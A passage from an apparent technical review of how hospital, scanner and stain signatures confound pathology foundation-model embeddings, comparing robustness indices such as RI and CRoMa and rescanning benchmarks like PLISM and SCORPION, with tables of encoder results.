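The share was above 20% for every encoder. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbors came from the same center. When this classifier mistook a breast tumor for a colon tumor, the nearest colon tiles almost always came from the same center as the breast tumor.

The 95% applies only to errors, so it does not show how many errors there were. It also does not prove that each error would disappear without the site signature, since some tiles contain too little tissue to classify by any method. Tiles from the same slide may have inflated the team's accuracy figures, but they cannot explain why the misleading neighbors share a center. Each slide in this dataset has one cancer type, so a neighbor with a different cancer type must come from a different slide.

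A trained linear classifier might ignore the directions that contain site information, so de Jong and colleagues compared the errors of k-NN with those of logistic regression. Logistic regression more often misclassified the tiles that k-NN often got wrong because of same-center neighbors. This suggests that the center affects both methods, but it is weaker evidence than the neighbor count, because a tile with ambiguous tissue would be difficult for both methods anyway.

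### How often hospital and diagnosis go together

CAMELYON16 has almost no natural correlation between hospital and label. According to Kömen and colleagues' slide counts, 39% of Radboud's slides and 42% of Utrecht's contain tumor, so the team had to introduce a correlation themselves.

TCGA is near the other extreme, since its site codes usually determine the cancer type. *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (2026) calls the contributing collection a perfect proxy for the label when researchers split TCGA at random. That paper classifies cancers from gene activity rather than images, but the same applies to any image classifier for cancer type that uses the same samples.

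Dehkharghanian and colleagues found signs that networks pick up this link without any deliberate confounding. Using a network trained on everyday photographs, they identified a slide's source site with 70% accuracy. Accuracy rose to more than 86% with KimiaNet, which has the same structure but was trained on TCGA slides labeled only by cancer type. Part of the gain may come from recognizing the organ, which narrows down the possible sites. But one would also expect a gain if features that identify the hospital help a network predict TCGA's cancer labels.

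Site signatures can also affect predictions of labels other than cancer type. In *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026) examined TCGA embeddings from five pathology foundation models as predictors of mutations in 16 driver genes, which help a cancer grow when mutated. They found confounding by cancer type that the AUROC did not reveal. A classifier can partly predict a mutation by recognizing a cancer in which it is common, and this raises the AUROC just as recognizing the mutation's own effects would. Because site and cancer type are linked in TCGA, a classifier could use a hospital's stain in the same way.

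Ordinary clinical practice also produces such links. De Jong and colleagues note that patient groups differ between centers, so cancer risk is likely to correlate with the center. A referral hospital that treats advanced disease will supply more severe cases than a screening clinic, and a study that combines the two will link severity to each laboratory's stain. These links are usually partial. The training set in which Kömen and colleagues made the link strong is therefore a better guide to practice than the one in which they made it complete, and it still produced a clear loss in performance.

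### Why validation in the same hospitals misses the fault

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. This part contains the same link between hospital and label as the rest, so the shortcut works there too. In the worked example, the classifier that uses the site scores 99% on such a test, and the one that uses only biology scores 84%. A developer who chose the classifier with the higher score would choose the one that fails when the link reverses.

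Validation during training can also miss a shortcut if the validation set contains the same link as the training set. Kömen and colleagues gave each validation set the same mix of hospitals and labels as its training set, and kept the version of the probe with the lowest validation loss. When hospital and label were completely linked, this step could not favor a probe that relied on biology over one that relied on the hospital. In a chest X-ray experiment with an engineered link between diagnosis and beam direction, *Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports 97.9% accuracy in validation but 39.6% on test images that broke the link.

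Zhang, Wu and colleagues measured how much validation at the training hospitals can overstate a probe's performance when nobody has deliberately linked site to label. They trained probes to recognize tumor in lung slides from three TCGA sites. In one test, all three sites contributed to both training and testing, but no slide was used for both. In the other, the probe was trained on two sites and tested on the third. The table gives the AUROC for seven pathology encoders and for ResNet-50, a network trained on everyday photographs.

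| Encoder | Same sites | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.919 | 0.858 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.911 | 0.881 |
| Hibou-L | 0.907 | 0.841 |
| Virchow2 | 0.897 | 0.855 |
| UNI2-h | 0.888 | 0.836 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.872 | 0.856 |
| CONCH | 0.815 | 0.799 |

Every encoder did worse at a new site, and their ranking changed. Phikon-v2 ranked first in the same-site test but fell behind H-optimus-1 at a new site, and Virchow2 lost its lead over ResNet-50. The lung comparison uses only 30 slides, so small differences between encoders mean little. On CAMELYON16, no pathology encoder lost more than 0.01. The losses also don't measure shortcuts alone, because a probe trained on two sites sees fewer slides, and an unfamiliar stain can cause errors even if the probe never used the site as a clue.

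Reporting results separately for each combination of hospital and label can reveal a partial link between the two without any new data. In the worked example with the 5-to-1 link, overall accuracy is about 90%, higher than the 84% from biology alone. But accuracy is 96% for the common combinations and only 58% for the rare ones, which exposes the problem. Kömen and colleagues also recommend balancing the training data, as Howard and colleagues had proposed. Neither approach is possible if one hospital supplied all the tumors, because the data then contain no counterexamples to test or rebalance.

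Developers then need data from other hospitals. One option is to split a multi-center collection so that no site appears in both training and validation. *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* does this with TCGA's site codes and defines a substantial drop in advance as a loss of more than 0.03 in balanced accuracy. A split by site cannot be used to evaluate a cancer type that only one site supplied. It also does not show whether a drop comes from laboratory technique or from differences between patients.

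Validation at an external hospital can still fail to expose a shortcut. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that a geographically separate cohort may share scanners, image processing or referral patterns with the training data, so the shortcut may still work. The choice of measure also matters, because the AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks cases. Suppose the classifier from the worked example moves to a new hospital where the site feature resembles that of hospital A for both tumor and normal tiles. Its AUROC there is 0.74, which is mediocre but still suggests some diagnostic value. At the original cutoff, however, it calls 91% of the normal tiles tumor. The AUROC alone would not reveal this, so an external validation also needs to report the errors at a cutoff fixed beforehand.

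## Robustness indices and multi-center benchmarks

A robustness index compares how strongly the disease and the center determine which images lie close together in the embedding space. It needs only the embeddings of some images whose class and center are known, so it can reveal center effects earlier than external validation, which happens after a team has chosen an encoder and trained a classifier on it.

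### Three ways to score a neighborhood

The indices start from one tile and its nearest neighbors, usually by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). Each neighbor has either the same biological class as the tile or another one, and comes from either the same center or another one. Abbreviations give the class first and the center second, so an SO neighbor has the same class but another center. Suppose a tile's 50 nearest neighbors divide as follows:

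| Type | Class | Center | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | same | same | 30 |
| SO | same | other | 8 |
| OS | other | same | 9 |
| OO | other | other | 3 |

de Jong and colleagues proposed the original Robustness Index. It divides the number of same-class neighbors by the number of same-center neighbors, after adding up each count over all tiles:

original index = (SS + SO) / (SS + OS).

The index for this neighborhood is 38/39, or 0.97. The 30 SS neighbors are counted in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the index toward 1. With 2 SO and 15 OS neighbors instead of 8 and 9, the center would clearly dominate, yet the index would fall only to 0.71.

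An SS neighbor may be close because of its class or its center, and an OO neighbor shares neither. The current Robustness Index (RI) therefore ignores both types:

RI = SO / (SO + OS).

RI ranges from 0 to 1. It is 8/17, or 0.47, for the neighborhood in the table and 0.12 for the one with 2 SO and 15 OS neighbors.

The Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa) uses distances instead of counts. For each tile, it takes the five nearest SO neighbors and the five nearest OS neighbors, however far away they are, and compares their mean distances:

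CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

If the mean distances are 0.20 for SO and 0.30 for OS, CRoMa is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. The score lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the SO neighbors are closer. It depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so 0.20 always means that the OS neighbors are 1.5 times as far away as the SO neighbors. In this example, RI slightly favors the center because there are more OS neighbors, while CRoMa favors biology because the nearest SO neighbors are closer.

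On their 2,000 TCGA tiles, with k set to 50, de Jong and colleagues measured an original index of 0.74 for Phikon-v2, 0.84 for Phikon, 0.88 for UNI and 0.93 for UNI2-h. Of the ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. An embedding that reflected only biology would score about 4 on these tiles, not infinity as the paper states, because roughly a quarter of a tile's same-class neighbors would still come from its own center by chance.

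### PathoROB

The current RI is the central score in PathoROB, the public benchmark from the 20-encoder study of June 2026. BIFOLD describes a collection of about 100,000 tiles, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centers, arranged in four datasets from three public sources. RI calculations use these parts of it:

| Dataset | Classes | Centers | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | tumor and normal lymph node | 2 | 20,400 |
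| TCGA 4×4 | 4 cancer types | 4 | 5,760 |
| TCGA 2×2 | 21 cancer types | 26 | 94 groups of 1,200, with repeats |
| Tolkach-ESCA | 6 types of esophageal tissue | 3 | 9,000 |

Every combination of class and center has the same number of tiles, so the center does not predict the class. TCGA 2×2 covers many centers by comparing only two cancer types and two centers at a time, then adding up the neighbor counts from all 94 groups.

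This balance does not make SO and OS neighbors equally likely in every dataset. In Tolkach-ESCA, a tile has 1,000 possible SO neighbors (500 from each of two other centers) but 2,500 possible OS neighbors (500 from each of five other classes). An embedding with no information would therefore score about 0.29 on Tolkach-ESCA and 0.5 on Camelyon, so the same RI is a better result on Tolkach-ESCA than on Camelyon.

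None of the 20 encoders in the study was fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 from the study's preprint. An average over several datasets can hide a very low score on one of them. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports a robustness index for Phikon-v2 of 0.62 on TCGA, 0.77 on Tolkach-ESCA and 0.02 on Camelyon. The average of 0.47 suggests that biology and center affect the embeddings about equally, but on Camelyon almost all the neighbors counted in the index came from the same center as the reference sample and belonged to a different biological class.

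Developers now use PathoROB to promote models and to build them. Aignostics, whose researchers helped create the benchmark, cites it as evidence that its own model, Atlas 2, is robust. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses PathoROB's robustness index (RI) to choose the final version of each retrained encoder, and warns that this biases its reported RI gains upward.

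### Tiles that RI leaves out

A tile contributes to RI only if at least one of its k nearest neighbors is SO or OS. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, which introduced CRoMa, shows that only 10% to 46% of Camelyon tiles met this condition, depending on the encoder. The RI scores for different encoders therefore describe different sets of tiles.

The cause is the way PathoROB chooses k. For each encoder, it finds the k from 1 to 91 at which a k-NN classifier best predicts the biological class. It then uses the median of these values, 11 on Camelyon, for all encoders. A small k suits the classifier because a tile's closest neighbors are mostly SS and therefore have the right class. But RI ignores SS neighbors, which make up 86% to 93% of the k neighbors. The first SO or OS neighbor typically appears at about rank 149. On TCGA 4×4 and Tolkach-ESCA, where k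 was 71 and 61, at least 99% and 67% of tiles, respectively, counted toward RI.

The researchers first tried to improve RI by giving closer neighbors more weight. Their margin-aware index, MaRI, replaces each count of 1 with exp(−d/τ), where d is the neighbor's distance and τ is the encoder's median distance to SO and OS neighbors. On Camelyon, MaRI stayed within 0.07 of RI for every encoder. Typically, fewer than 5% of the counted tiles had both SO and OS neighbors in the window, and weighting cannot change the result for a tile with only one of these types.

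CRoMa searches as far as necessary, so every tile receives a score. The table shows results on Camelyon for eight of the 20 pathology encoders and for DINOv2-B, the encoder for everyday photographs.

| Encoder | RI | Tiles counted in RI | Median CRoMa | Tiles with CRoMa ≤ 0 | Mean CRoMa of lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 31.4% | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.662 | 35.9% | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
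| GenBio-PathFM | 0.842 | 38.3% | 0.19 | 9.2% | −0.07 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 | 19.8% | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| UNI2-h | 0.515 | 13.0% | 0.04 | 37.0% | −0.21 |
| UNI | 0.108 | 9.6% | −0.03 | 65.1% | −0.22 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 16.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% | −0.50 |
| Hibou-L | 0.013 | 12.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.561 | 68.0% | 0.05 | 34.5% | −0.18 |

Thirteen of the 20 pathology encoders had a positive median CRoMa. At the other extreme, Hibou-L's median of −0.44 means that for a typical tile, the nearest SO neighbors were about 2.6 times as far away as the nearest OS neighbors. RI and CRoMa can lead to quite different conclusions about the same encoder. UNI's RI of 0.108, which was calculated from less than a tenth of the tiles, suggests that the center dominates heavily. But its median CRoMa is close to zero, so the two distances are nearly equal for a typical tile.

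For every encoder, the center also outweighed biology in some tiles. The mean of the lowest tenth of scores was negative for all 20 encoders on Camelyon, TCGA 4×4 and Tolkach-ESCA. Encoders with the same median score can differ in how many low-scoring tiles they have. Virchow2 and CONCH both have a median of 0.20, but CONCH has almost twice as many tiles at or below zero.

The web page for *croma*, the study's software, now ranks 25 pathology encoders. Mascaret, a version of Midnight-12k that Filiot and colleagues retrained for robustness, ranks first. The mean of its lowest tenth of tile scores is −0.02 on Camelyon, −0.11 on TCGA 4×4 and 0.01 on Tolkach-ESCA. The Tolkach-ESCA mean is the first in the published rankings to be above zero, though some of the scores it averages may still be negative.

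A robustness score is of little use for judging an encoder without a measure of how well the encoder captures disease. DINOv2-B has a higher median robustness score on Camelyon than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, but a k-NN classifier recognized tumor less accurately from its embeddings (0.919) than from those of any pathology encoder.

CRoMa adds little to RI for ranking encoders. The two rankings correlated at 0.93 to 0.95 on the three datasets, and on Camelyon a k-NN probe for the center predicted both about equally well. The main benefit of CRoMa is that researchers can find the tiles with low scores and check whether they share a tumor type or a hospital, although the study proposes this use without testing it.

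CRoMa rankings were also similar across datasets, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The main exception was Midnight-12k, which came seventh on Camelyon but first on the other two datasets. It was trained only on TCGA, so it may have had an advantage on TCGA 4×4. To test this, the researchers added TCGA cases to Tolkach-ESCA. For Midnight-12k, the ratio of OS to SO distances was 2.5 times as high on these cases as on the rest, compared with 1.35 times for Phikon, which was also trained only on TCGA, and 1.21 times for DINOv2-B. Midnight-12k still ranked first without the TCGA cases, so familiarity with TCGA may have increased its lead but does not explain all of it.

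### Scores for whole slides

The same study also used PCaBiop, a benchmark of 1,000 prostate biopsies, to score the four whole-slide encoders from its shortcut experiment. Each of the two centers contributed 250 benign and 250 cancerous biopsies.

| Slide encoder | Accuracy for cancer | Accuracy for center | RI | Slides counted in RI | Median CRoMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.281 | 10.1% | 0.26 |
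| MOOZY | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.236 | 24.3% | −0.02 |
| TITAN | 0.915 | 1.000 | 0.015 | 49.1% | −0.30 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.716 | 0.995 | 0.014 | 63.9% | −0.41 |

PRISM was the only model with a positive median. Its RI leads to the opposite conclusion because it is calculated from each slide's three nearest neighbors, and only a tenth of the slides had an SO or OS neighbor among them. MOOZY recognized cancer best but had a slightly negative median, so accurate diagnosis within a dataset does not guarantee robustness.

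When the researchers replaced the two classes with six grades of increasing aggressiveness, all four medians were negative, from −0.47 to −0.09. Neighboring grades look more alike than benign tissue and cancer do, so the biological differences are smaller relative to the differences between centers. But this comparison used 3,000 biopsies and a different calculation that scored each pair of grades separately, so the finer grades may not account for the whole drop.

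### Do robustness scores predict shortcut losses?

An index is more useful if it predicts which encoders will lead to shortcut errors. To test this, the researchers ran their shortcut experiment on tiles as well as prostate biopsies. They measured the link between center and class with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a complete link). PathoROB's own summary, average performance drop, averages the relative change in accuracy over all values of V:

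average performance drop = mean of [a(V) / a(0) − 1],

where a(V) is the accuracy of a probe trained with link V. This treats a fall from 60% to 50% in a two-class task the same as a fall from 95% to 79%, although the first probe has lost everything it had learned and the second about a third. The CRoMa study therefore compares the change with the accuracy above chance, and calculates the area under the resulting curve:

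normalized loss = ∫₀¹ [a(V) − a(0)] / [a(0) − chance] dV.

A value of 0 means no loss, and more negative values mean larger losses. Across the 20 tile encoders, those with higher median CRoMa tended to lose less. For tests at centers that had supplied training data, the rank correlation between median CRoMa and this measure was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on both TCGA 4×4 and Tolkach-ESCA. At new centers, the correlations were 0.64, 0.85 and 0.77, respectively. The relationship may be weaker there because an unfamiliar stain can cause errors even without a shortcut.

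On Camelyon and TCGA 4×4, the index and the in-domain probe experiment used the same tiles, which may have raised the correlations. On Tolkach-ESCA, the two used different sets of tiles, and the correlation was still 0.93. RI predicted the losses almost as well, with in-domain correlations of 0.86 to 0.92, even though its Camelyon score left out some tiles. Either score is therefore reasonable for shortlisting encoders, although the experiments involved a link that researchers had created deliberately.

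### A silhouette index for skin cancer

Both RI and CRoMa need a class label for every image. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, propose an index that needs only the center. They used 621 slides of six skin tumor types from hospitals in Valencia and Granada, which had different scanners. For each slide they averaged the tile embeddings, then reduced the result to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for drawing maps of high-dimensional data. On this map they calculated the silhouette coefficient, which for each slide is

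s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the mean distance to other slides from the same hospital and b is the mean distance to slides from the other one. The average is near 0 if the hospitals overlap and near 1 if they form separate clusters.

The eight encoders scored from 0.028 for KEEP to 0.686 for PLIP, and the scores had an absolute correlation of 0.89 with the original Robustness Index. The silhouette index is convenient when classes are unknown, but it does not measure how strongly the embeddings reflect disease. It also depends on t-SNE, which distorts distances between clusters.

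Meseguer and colleagues then classified the tumors with two methods. One learned which tiles to weight most heavily, and the other assigned each slide to the class with the most similar average embedding. The second was about 12 percentage points less accurate on average, and its accuracy was somewhat more closely related to the silhouette index. Virchow2 was the most accurate encoder with both methods, despite a middling silhouette index of 0.30.

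### Several scores for one encoder

Virchow2's original robustness index is 1.2 in the study by de Jong and colleagues but 0.78 in the skin cancer study. Its current robustness index (RI) is 0.81 on Camelyon. The current RI cannot be compared with the other two values because it uses a different formula and cannot exceed 1.

The two original indices also differ in k, which was 50 for the TCGA tiles and 25 for the skin slides. An encoder's tendency to group images by class or center is clearest among close neighbors. If k included the whole dataset, every encoder would get the same score, determined only by the numbers of images in each class and center. For the TCGA tiles that score is 1, because two random tiles have about a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a center. For the skin slides it is about 0.4, because two random slides have a 20% chance of sharing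 a tumor type but a 51% chance of sharing a hospital. Virchow2's score of 0.78 on skin is well above that, and does not show that it was less robust there.

Scores for the same encoder can differ even with the same formula and dataset. Most of these encoders are transformers that produce one vector for the whole tile, the class token, and another for each small patch within it. Some researchers use only the class token, while others append the average of the patch vectors, which doubles the length of the embedding. For H-optimus-0 on Camelyon, the CRoMa study used the class token and obtained an RI of 0.659, while Filiot and colleagues used the longer embedding and obtained 0.703. For UNI2-h, the scores were 0.515 and 0.544. Both teams used the longer embedding for Midnight-12k and obtained 0.478.

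The choice of embedding probably explains only part of these gaps. Both teams used the longer embedding for the small encoder H0-mini, but their scores were 0.741 and 0.717. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports 0.679 for H-optimus-0 with PathoROB's own software, compared with a published value of 0.705, and gives no reason for the difference. Moderate changes in k had little effect on Tolkach-ESCA, where Midnight-12k scored 0.943 with k = 61 and 0.941 with k = 46. A difference of 0.03 between two encoders in different papers is too small to rank them, and a fair comparison requires the same tiles, k and type of embedding.

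### Differences within a center

Center labels also miss variation between slides from one hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte studied this with prostate biopsies from nine Radboud patients, one per patient. Each slide contains benign tissue and at least two Gleason patterns, the growth patterns that pathologists use to judge how aggressive a prostate cancer is. Across seven encoders, classifiers identified the slide a tile came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy remained high after conversion to grayscale, so color alone does not explain it.

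The team then trained k-NN classifiers to recognize the tissue pattern. Accuracy was 72% to 80% when training and test tiles came from the same slide, but 47% to 60% on a slide the classifier had not seen. The slide signature may not account for the whole gap of 20 to 27 percentage points, because the mix of patterns varies between slides and a classifier trained on part of a slide can learn that slide's mix. By the paper's tile counts, always choosing a slide's most common pattern would be right 55% of the time on average. Always choosing pattern 4 would score 46% across slides, which the weakest encoders barely beat.

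A weaker slide signature did not guarantee better grading. HistoEncoder, an encoder trained on prostate tissue, had the strongest slide signature but also the highest accuracy on new slides. Virchow2 had one of the weakest signatures and tied for the lowest accuracy. The comparison used only nine slides, so this ranking could easily change in a larger sample.

### Confounders without labels

An index can test only recorded factors. If a hospital replaces its scanner halfway through a study and the dataset records only the hospital, tumor tiles from the old and new scanners count as SS neighbors, which RI and CRoMa ignore. The new scanner could shift every embedding a long way without lowering either score. The same applies to a gradual change in staining, such as the one that let Schmitt and colleagues partly predict when a hospital had prepared its slides.

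A low score alone also can't be traced to a particular difference between centers. Filiot and colleagues plotted Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon tiles. Tiles from the three hospitals whose slides were scanned with the same scanner model formed one cluster, while those from Utrecht and LabPON each formed their own. This suggests that the scanner accounts for much of that encoder's center signature, but Utrecht and LabPON also prepared their own slides, so the plot cannot separate the effects of scanning and staining. PLISM and SCORPION allow a more direct test because they contain repeated scans of the same tissue.

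Unrecorded biological differences cause the opposite error. If one hospital treats more advanced tumors but its tiles are labeled only "tumor", they may lie far from other hospitals' tumor tiles because the disease differs. Both indices would penalize the encoder for that distance, although a pathologist would want the embedding to reflect how advanced a tumor is.

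## Tests on rescanned and restained slides

A center label combines the effects of fixation, cutting, staining, scanning and the local patients. Researchers can separate some of these effects with a matched acquisition, in which they image the same tissue under two or more technical conditions. If a laboratory scans one glass slide on two machines, the patient, fixation, section and stain are the same in both images, so any difference between the two embeddings comes from the scanning.

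### PLISM and SCORPION

PLISM is a public dataset built from a tissue microarray, a block holding small samples of 46 tissue types. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, the dataset's creators cut consecutive sections from the block, stained them under 13 H&E conditions and scanned each one on seven slide scanners. Software then aligned the resulting 91 whole-slide images so that each tile has a counterpart in every other image. Of the 4,095 possible pairs of images, 273 differ only in scanner, 546 only in staining and 3,276 in both. Each staining condition needed its own section, so images that differ in staining also show different sections.

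In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied only the scanner. They scanned each of 48 slides on all five machines and aligned the images. They took ten regions from each slide, each 0.8 millimeters wide, which gave 480 tissue samples and 2,400 images.

They also showed that plotting images without matching them by region can hide a consistent scanner effect. When they plotted all the images together using features from a network trained on everyday photographs, the five scanners overlapped heavily because the images differed more by tissue than by scanner. They then measured how far each image lay from the Aperio AT2 image of the same region. This removed most of the variation due to tissue, and the scanners formed clearly separate groups.

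### How far the embeddings move

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two matched tiles. But an encoder that gave every tile almost the same embedding would score close to the maximum of 1, so this similarity means little unless it is compared with the similarity between unrelated tiles.

Retrieval provides that comparison by ranking the candidate tiles by their similarity to each tile and checking whether the true match is near the top. Top-10 accuracy is the share of tiles whose match is among the first ten. *DistillPath* (2026), which presents a small encoder trained to imitate larger ones, uses 8,139 PLISM tiles, so guessing would place the true match in the first ten only about 0.1% of the time. Filiot and colleagues point out that the test is demanding because adjacent tiles can look nearly identical, and an encoder may rank one of them above the true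 match. In their retrieval test on SCORPION, H-Optimus-0 reached a mean average precision of 0.91, where 1 means that the true matches always come first.

The table shows PLISM results for seven encoders, reported by Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) in *HERO*. They developed the HERO encoder at the company Caris Life Sciences and took the other encoders' results from a public leaderboard.

| Encoder | Cosine similarity | Top-10, new scanner | Top-10, new stain | Top-10, both new |
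|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | 0.933 | 0.793 | 0.424 | 0.280 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.685 | 0.744 | 0.327 | 0.166 |
| Virchow2 | 0.777 | 0.609 | 0.306 | 0.163 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.118 | 0.054 |
| UNI | 0.547 | 0.532 | 0.169 | 0.053 |
| UNI2-h | 0.591 | 0.501 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.557 | 0.064 | 0.030 | 0.003 |

A new stain disrupted retrieval more than a new scanner for every encoder, and changing both was worse still. With H-Optimus-0, the matching tile was among the first ten results for 74% of tiles after a change of scanner, 33% after a change of stain and 17% after both. Cosine similarity does not always predict retrieval. UNI and Phikon-v2 have almost the same cosine similarity, but UNI found the matching tile on a new scanner about eight times as often.

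These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary staining differences. Part of the drop comes from the change of section. PLISM also includes two conditions with overnight exposure to hematoxylin, which *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* excludes as unrealistically intense. At least one of these conditions appears in 23 of the 78 possible stain pairs, but the results are medians, so a minority of extreme pairs can have only a limited effect.

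### Stable rankings, shifting probabilities

A change in an embedding affects a patient only if it changes a prediction. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested both embeddings and predictions in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines, two of them the same Hamamatsu model, and compared 13 pathology encoders and a ResNet trained on everyday photographs.

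One test averaged the tile embeddings for each slide and looked for the nearest slide from another scanner. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, the nearest slide was the same physical slide in 81.8% of cases with CONCHv1.5 but only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Between the two Hamamatsu scanners, matching was almost perfect for every encoder, so scanning a slide twice does not by itself cause the mismatches. The ResNet had the smallest cosine distances between scans of the same slide but was among the worst at matching them, because it placed all the slides close together.

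The team then trained classifiers on TCGA breast cancer slides to predict tumor grade and three routine biomarkers, and applied them to the images from each scanner. The AUROC, which many of these papers call AUC, stayed largely stable, although grading was somewhat worse on one of the Grundium scanners for most encoders. But the predicted probabilities shifted systematically between scanners, and the final classifications changed as well. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if every slide gets the same classification on all five scanners and 0 if agreement is no better than chance, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the encoder and task.

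A simple kind of shift would produce this pattern. When Filiot and colleagues plotted H-Optimus-0's PLISM embeddings for one stain, the cloud of points kept a similar shape from scanner to scanner. This suggests that a change of scanner adds roughly the same vector c to every embedding z. The score of a linear classifier with weights w and constant b then becomes

w · (z + c) + b = (w · z + b) + w · c.

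Every score moves by the same amount, w · c. This preserves the order of the slides, and therefore the AUROC, but changes the probabilities unless c is perpendicular to w. Thiringer and colleagues' classifiers also learned how much weight to give each tile, so their scores need not all shift by exactly the same amount.

Suppose a classifier predicts whether a tumor has a certain mutation, and half of the tumors have it. On scanner A, the log-odds are normally distributed with a mean of +2 for tumors with the mutation and −2 for those without, and a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. The predicted probabilities are then calibrated. The laboratory calls a tumor positive when the probability exceeds 50%, or log-odds of 0. The classifier finds 84% of the mutated tumors (its sensitivity) and correctly calls 84% of the unmutated ones negative (its specificity).

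Scanner B lowers every log-odds value by 1.5. A tumor with a probability of 70% on scanner A gets 34% on scanner B and changes from positive to negative. Sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 96%, while the AUROC is 0.92 on both scanners. Among 1,000 tumors with the mutation, the classifier misses 401 instead of 159. Lowering the probability cutoff on scanner B to 18% would restore the original performance, but the laboratory would first have to notice the shift.

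Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, found a similar error in a small network they had trained to imitate a foundation model. The network classified candidate cells in breast cancer images as dividing or not dividing. On images from a Hamamatsu scanner that had supplied no training images, it labeled 21% of the candidates as dividing, when 35% actually were, so it found at most 60% of the dividing cells.

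Much of the drop in performance came from the cutoff. The team tested the network on each of three scanners after training it on images from the other two. Adding one constant to all the scores for the new scanner raised the average F1 from 0.725 to 0.762. Choosing the cutoff with the new scanner's own labels did no better. The three scanners' images show different patients, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the scanner as rescanning the same slides would.

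### How much the scanner changes a diagnosis

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, measured how much predictions varied between scanners, using 323 lung cancer specimens each scanned on six machines. They trained classifiers on public slides to predict mutations in EGFR, a gene that helps determine treatment, and tested them on 224 of the rescanned specimens. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of its six log-odds scores by the absolute value of their mean, and averaged this coefficient of variation over all specimens.

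| Encoder | Coefficient of variation across scanners | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.821 |
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.738 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.733 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.744 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.736 |

These results are from before the team applied ScanGen, a training method that uses paired scans to reduce the variation. They show that all five encoders were sensitive to the scanner, but a coefficient of 0.4 does not mean that probabilities changed by 40%. If two scans of a specimen have log-odds of 0 and 0.2, the standard deviation is at least as large as the mean, so the coefficient is at least 1, yet the probabilities are 50% and 55%. Specimens near the cutoff can therefore raise the average coefficient a lot even if their probabilities change little.

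*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) found a smaller scanner effect in prostate cancer grading. Researchers scanned the same slides on Hamamatsu, Leica and Grundium machines and compared the grades that their models assigned. Average agreement between scanners, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.91 for the model built on UNI and 0.93 for the one built on Virchow2. Most slides received the same grade on every scanner, and most of the others differed by one grade.

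The choice of measure probably explains much of the contrast. A grade stays the same until the score crosses a boundary, so comparing grades can miss a shift that comparing probabilities or log-odds would detect. Quadratic weighting also penalizes a one-grade difference only a quarter as much as a two-grade difference. The prostate result is more relevant to a laboratory that reports only grades. If treatment depends on whether a probability exceeds a cutoff, even a small shift can change the decision for patients whose probabilities are close to that cutoff.

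### Does stain or scanner matter more?

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, found signs that scanning affects embeddings more than staining does, whereas on PLISM staining disrupted retrieval more. They took one case of each of 14 soft tissue tumors, including several sarcomas, cut 30 consecutive sections from each and sent them to 30 British hospital laboratories for routine H&E staining. They scanned the returned slides on three machines. On a two-dimensional map of UNI2-h's tile embeddings, each tumor type split into three groups, one for each scanner, with no visible grouping by laboratory. Embeddings from the whole-slide encoder TITAN showed little separation by scanner or laboratory.

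One likely reason for the disagreement is that PLISM includes deliberately varied staining recipes, while the hospitals all used protocols meant for routine diagnosis. The map is also a weaker test than retrieval. Three scanners are easier to pick out by eye than 30 laboratories, and a two-dimensional map can hide differences. For example, Carloni and colleagues' map of UNI embeddings showed no clear scanner groups, although predictions from UNI varied about as much between scanners as those from Phikon.

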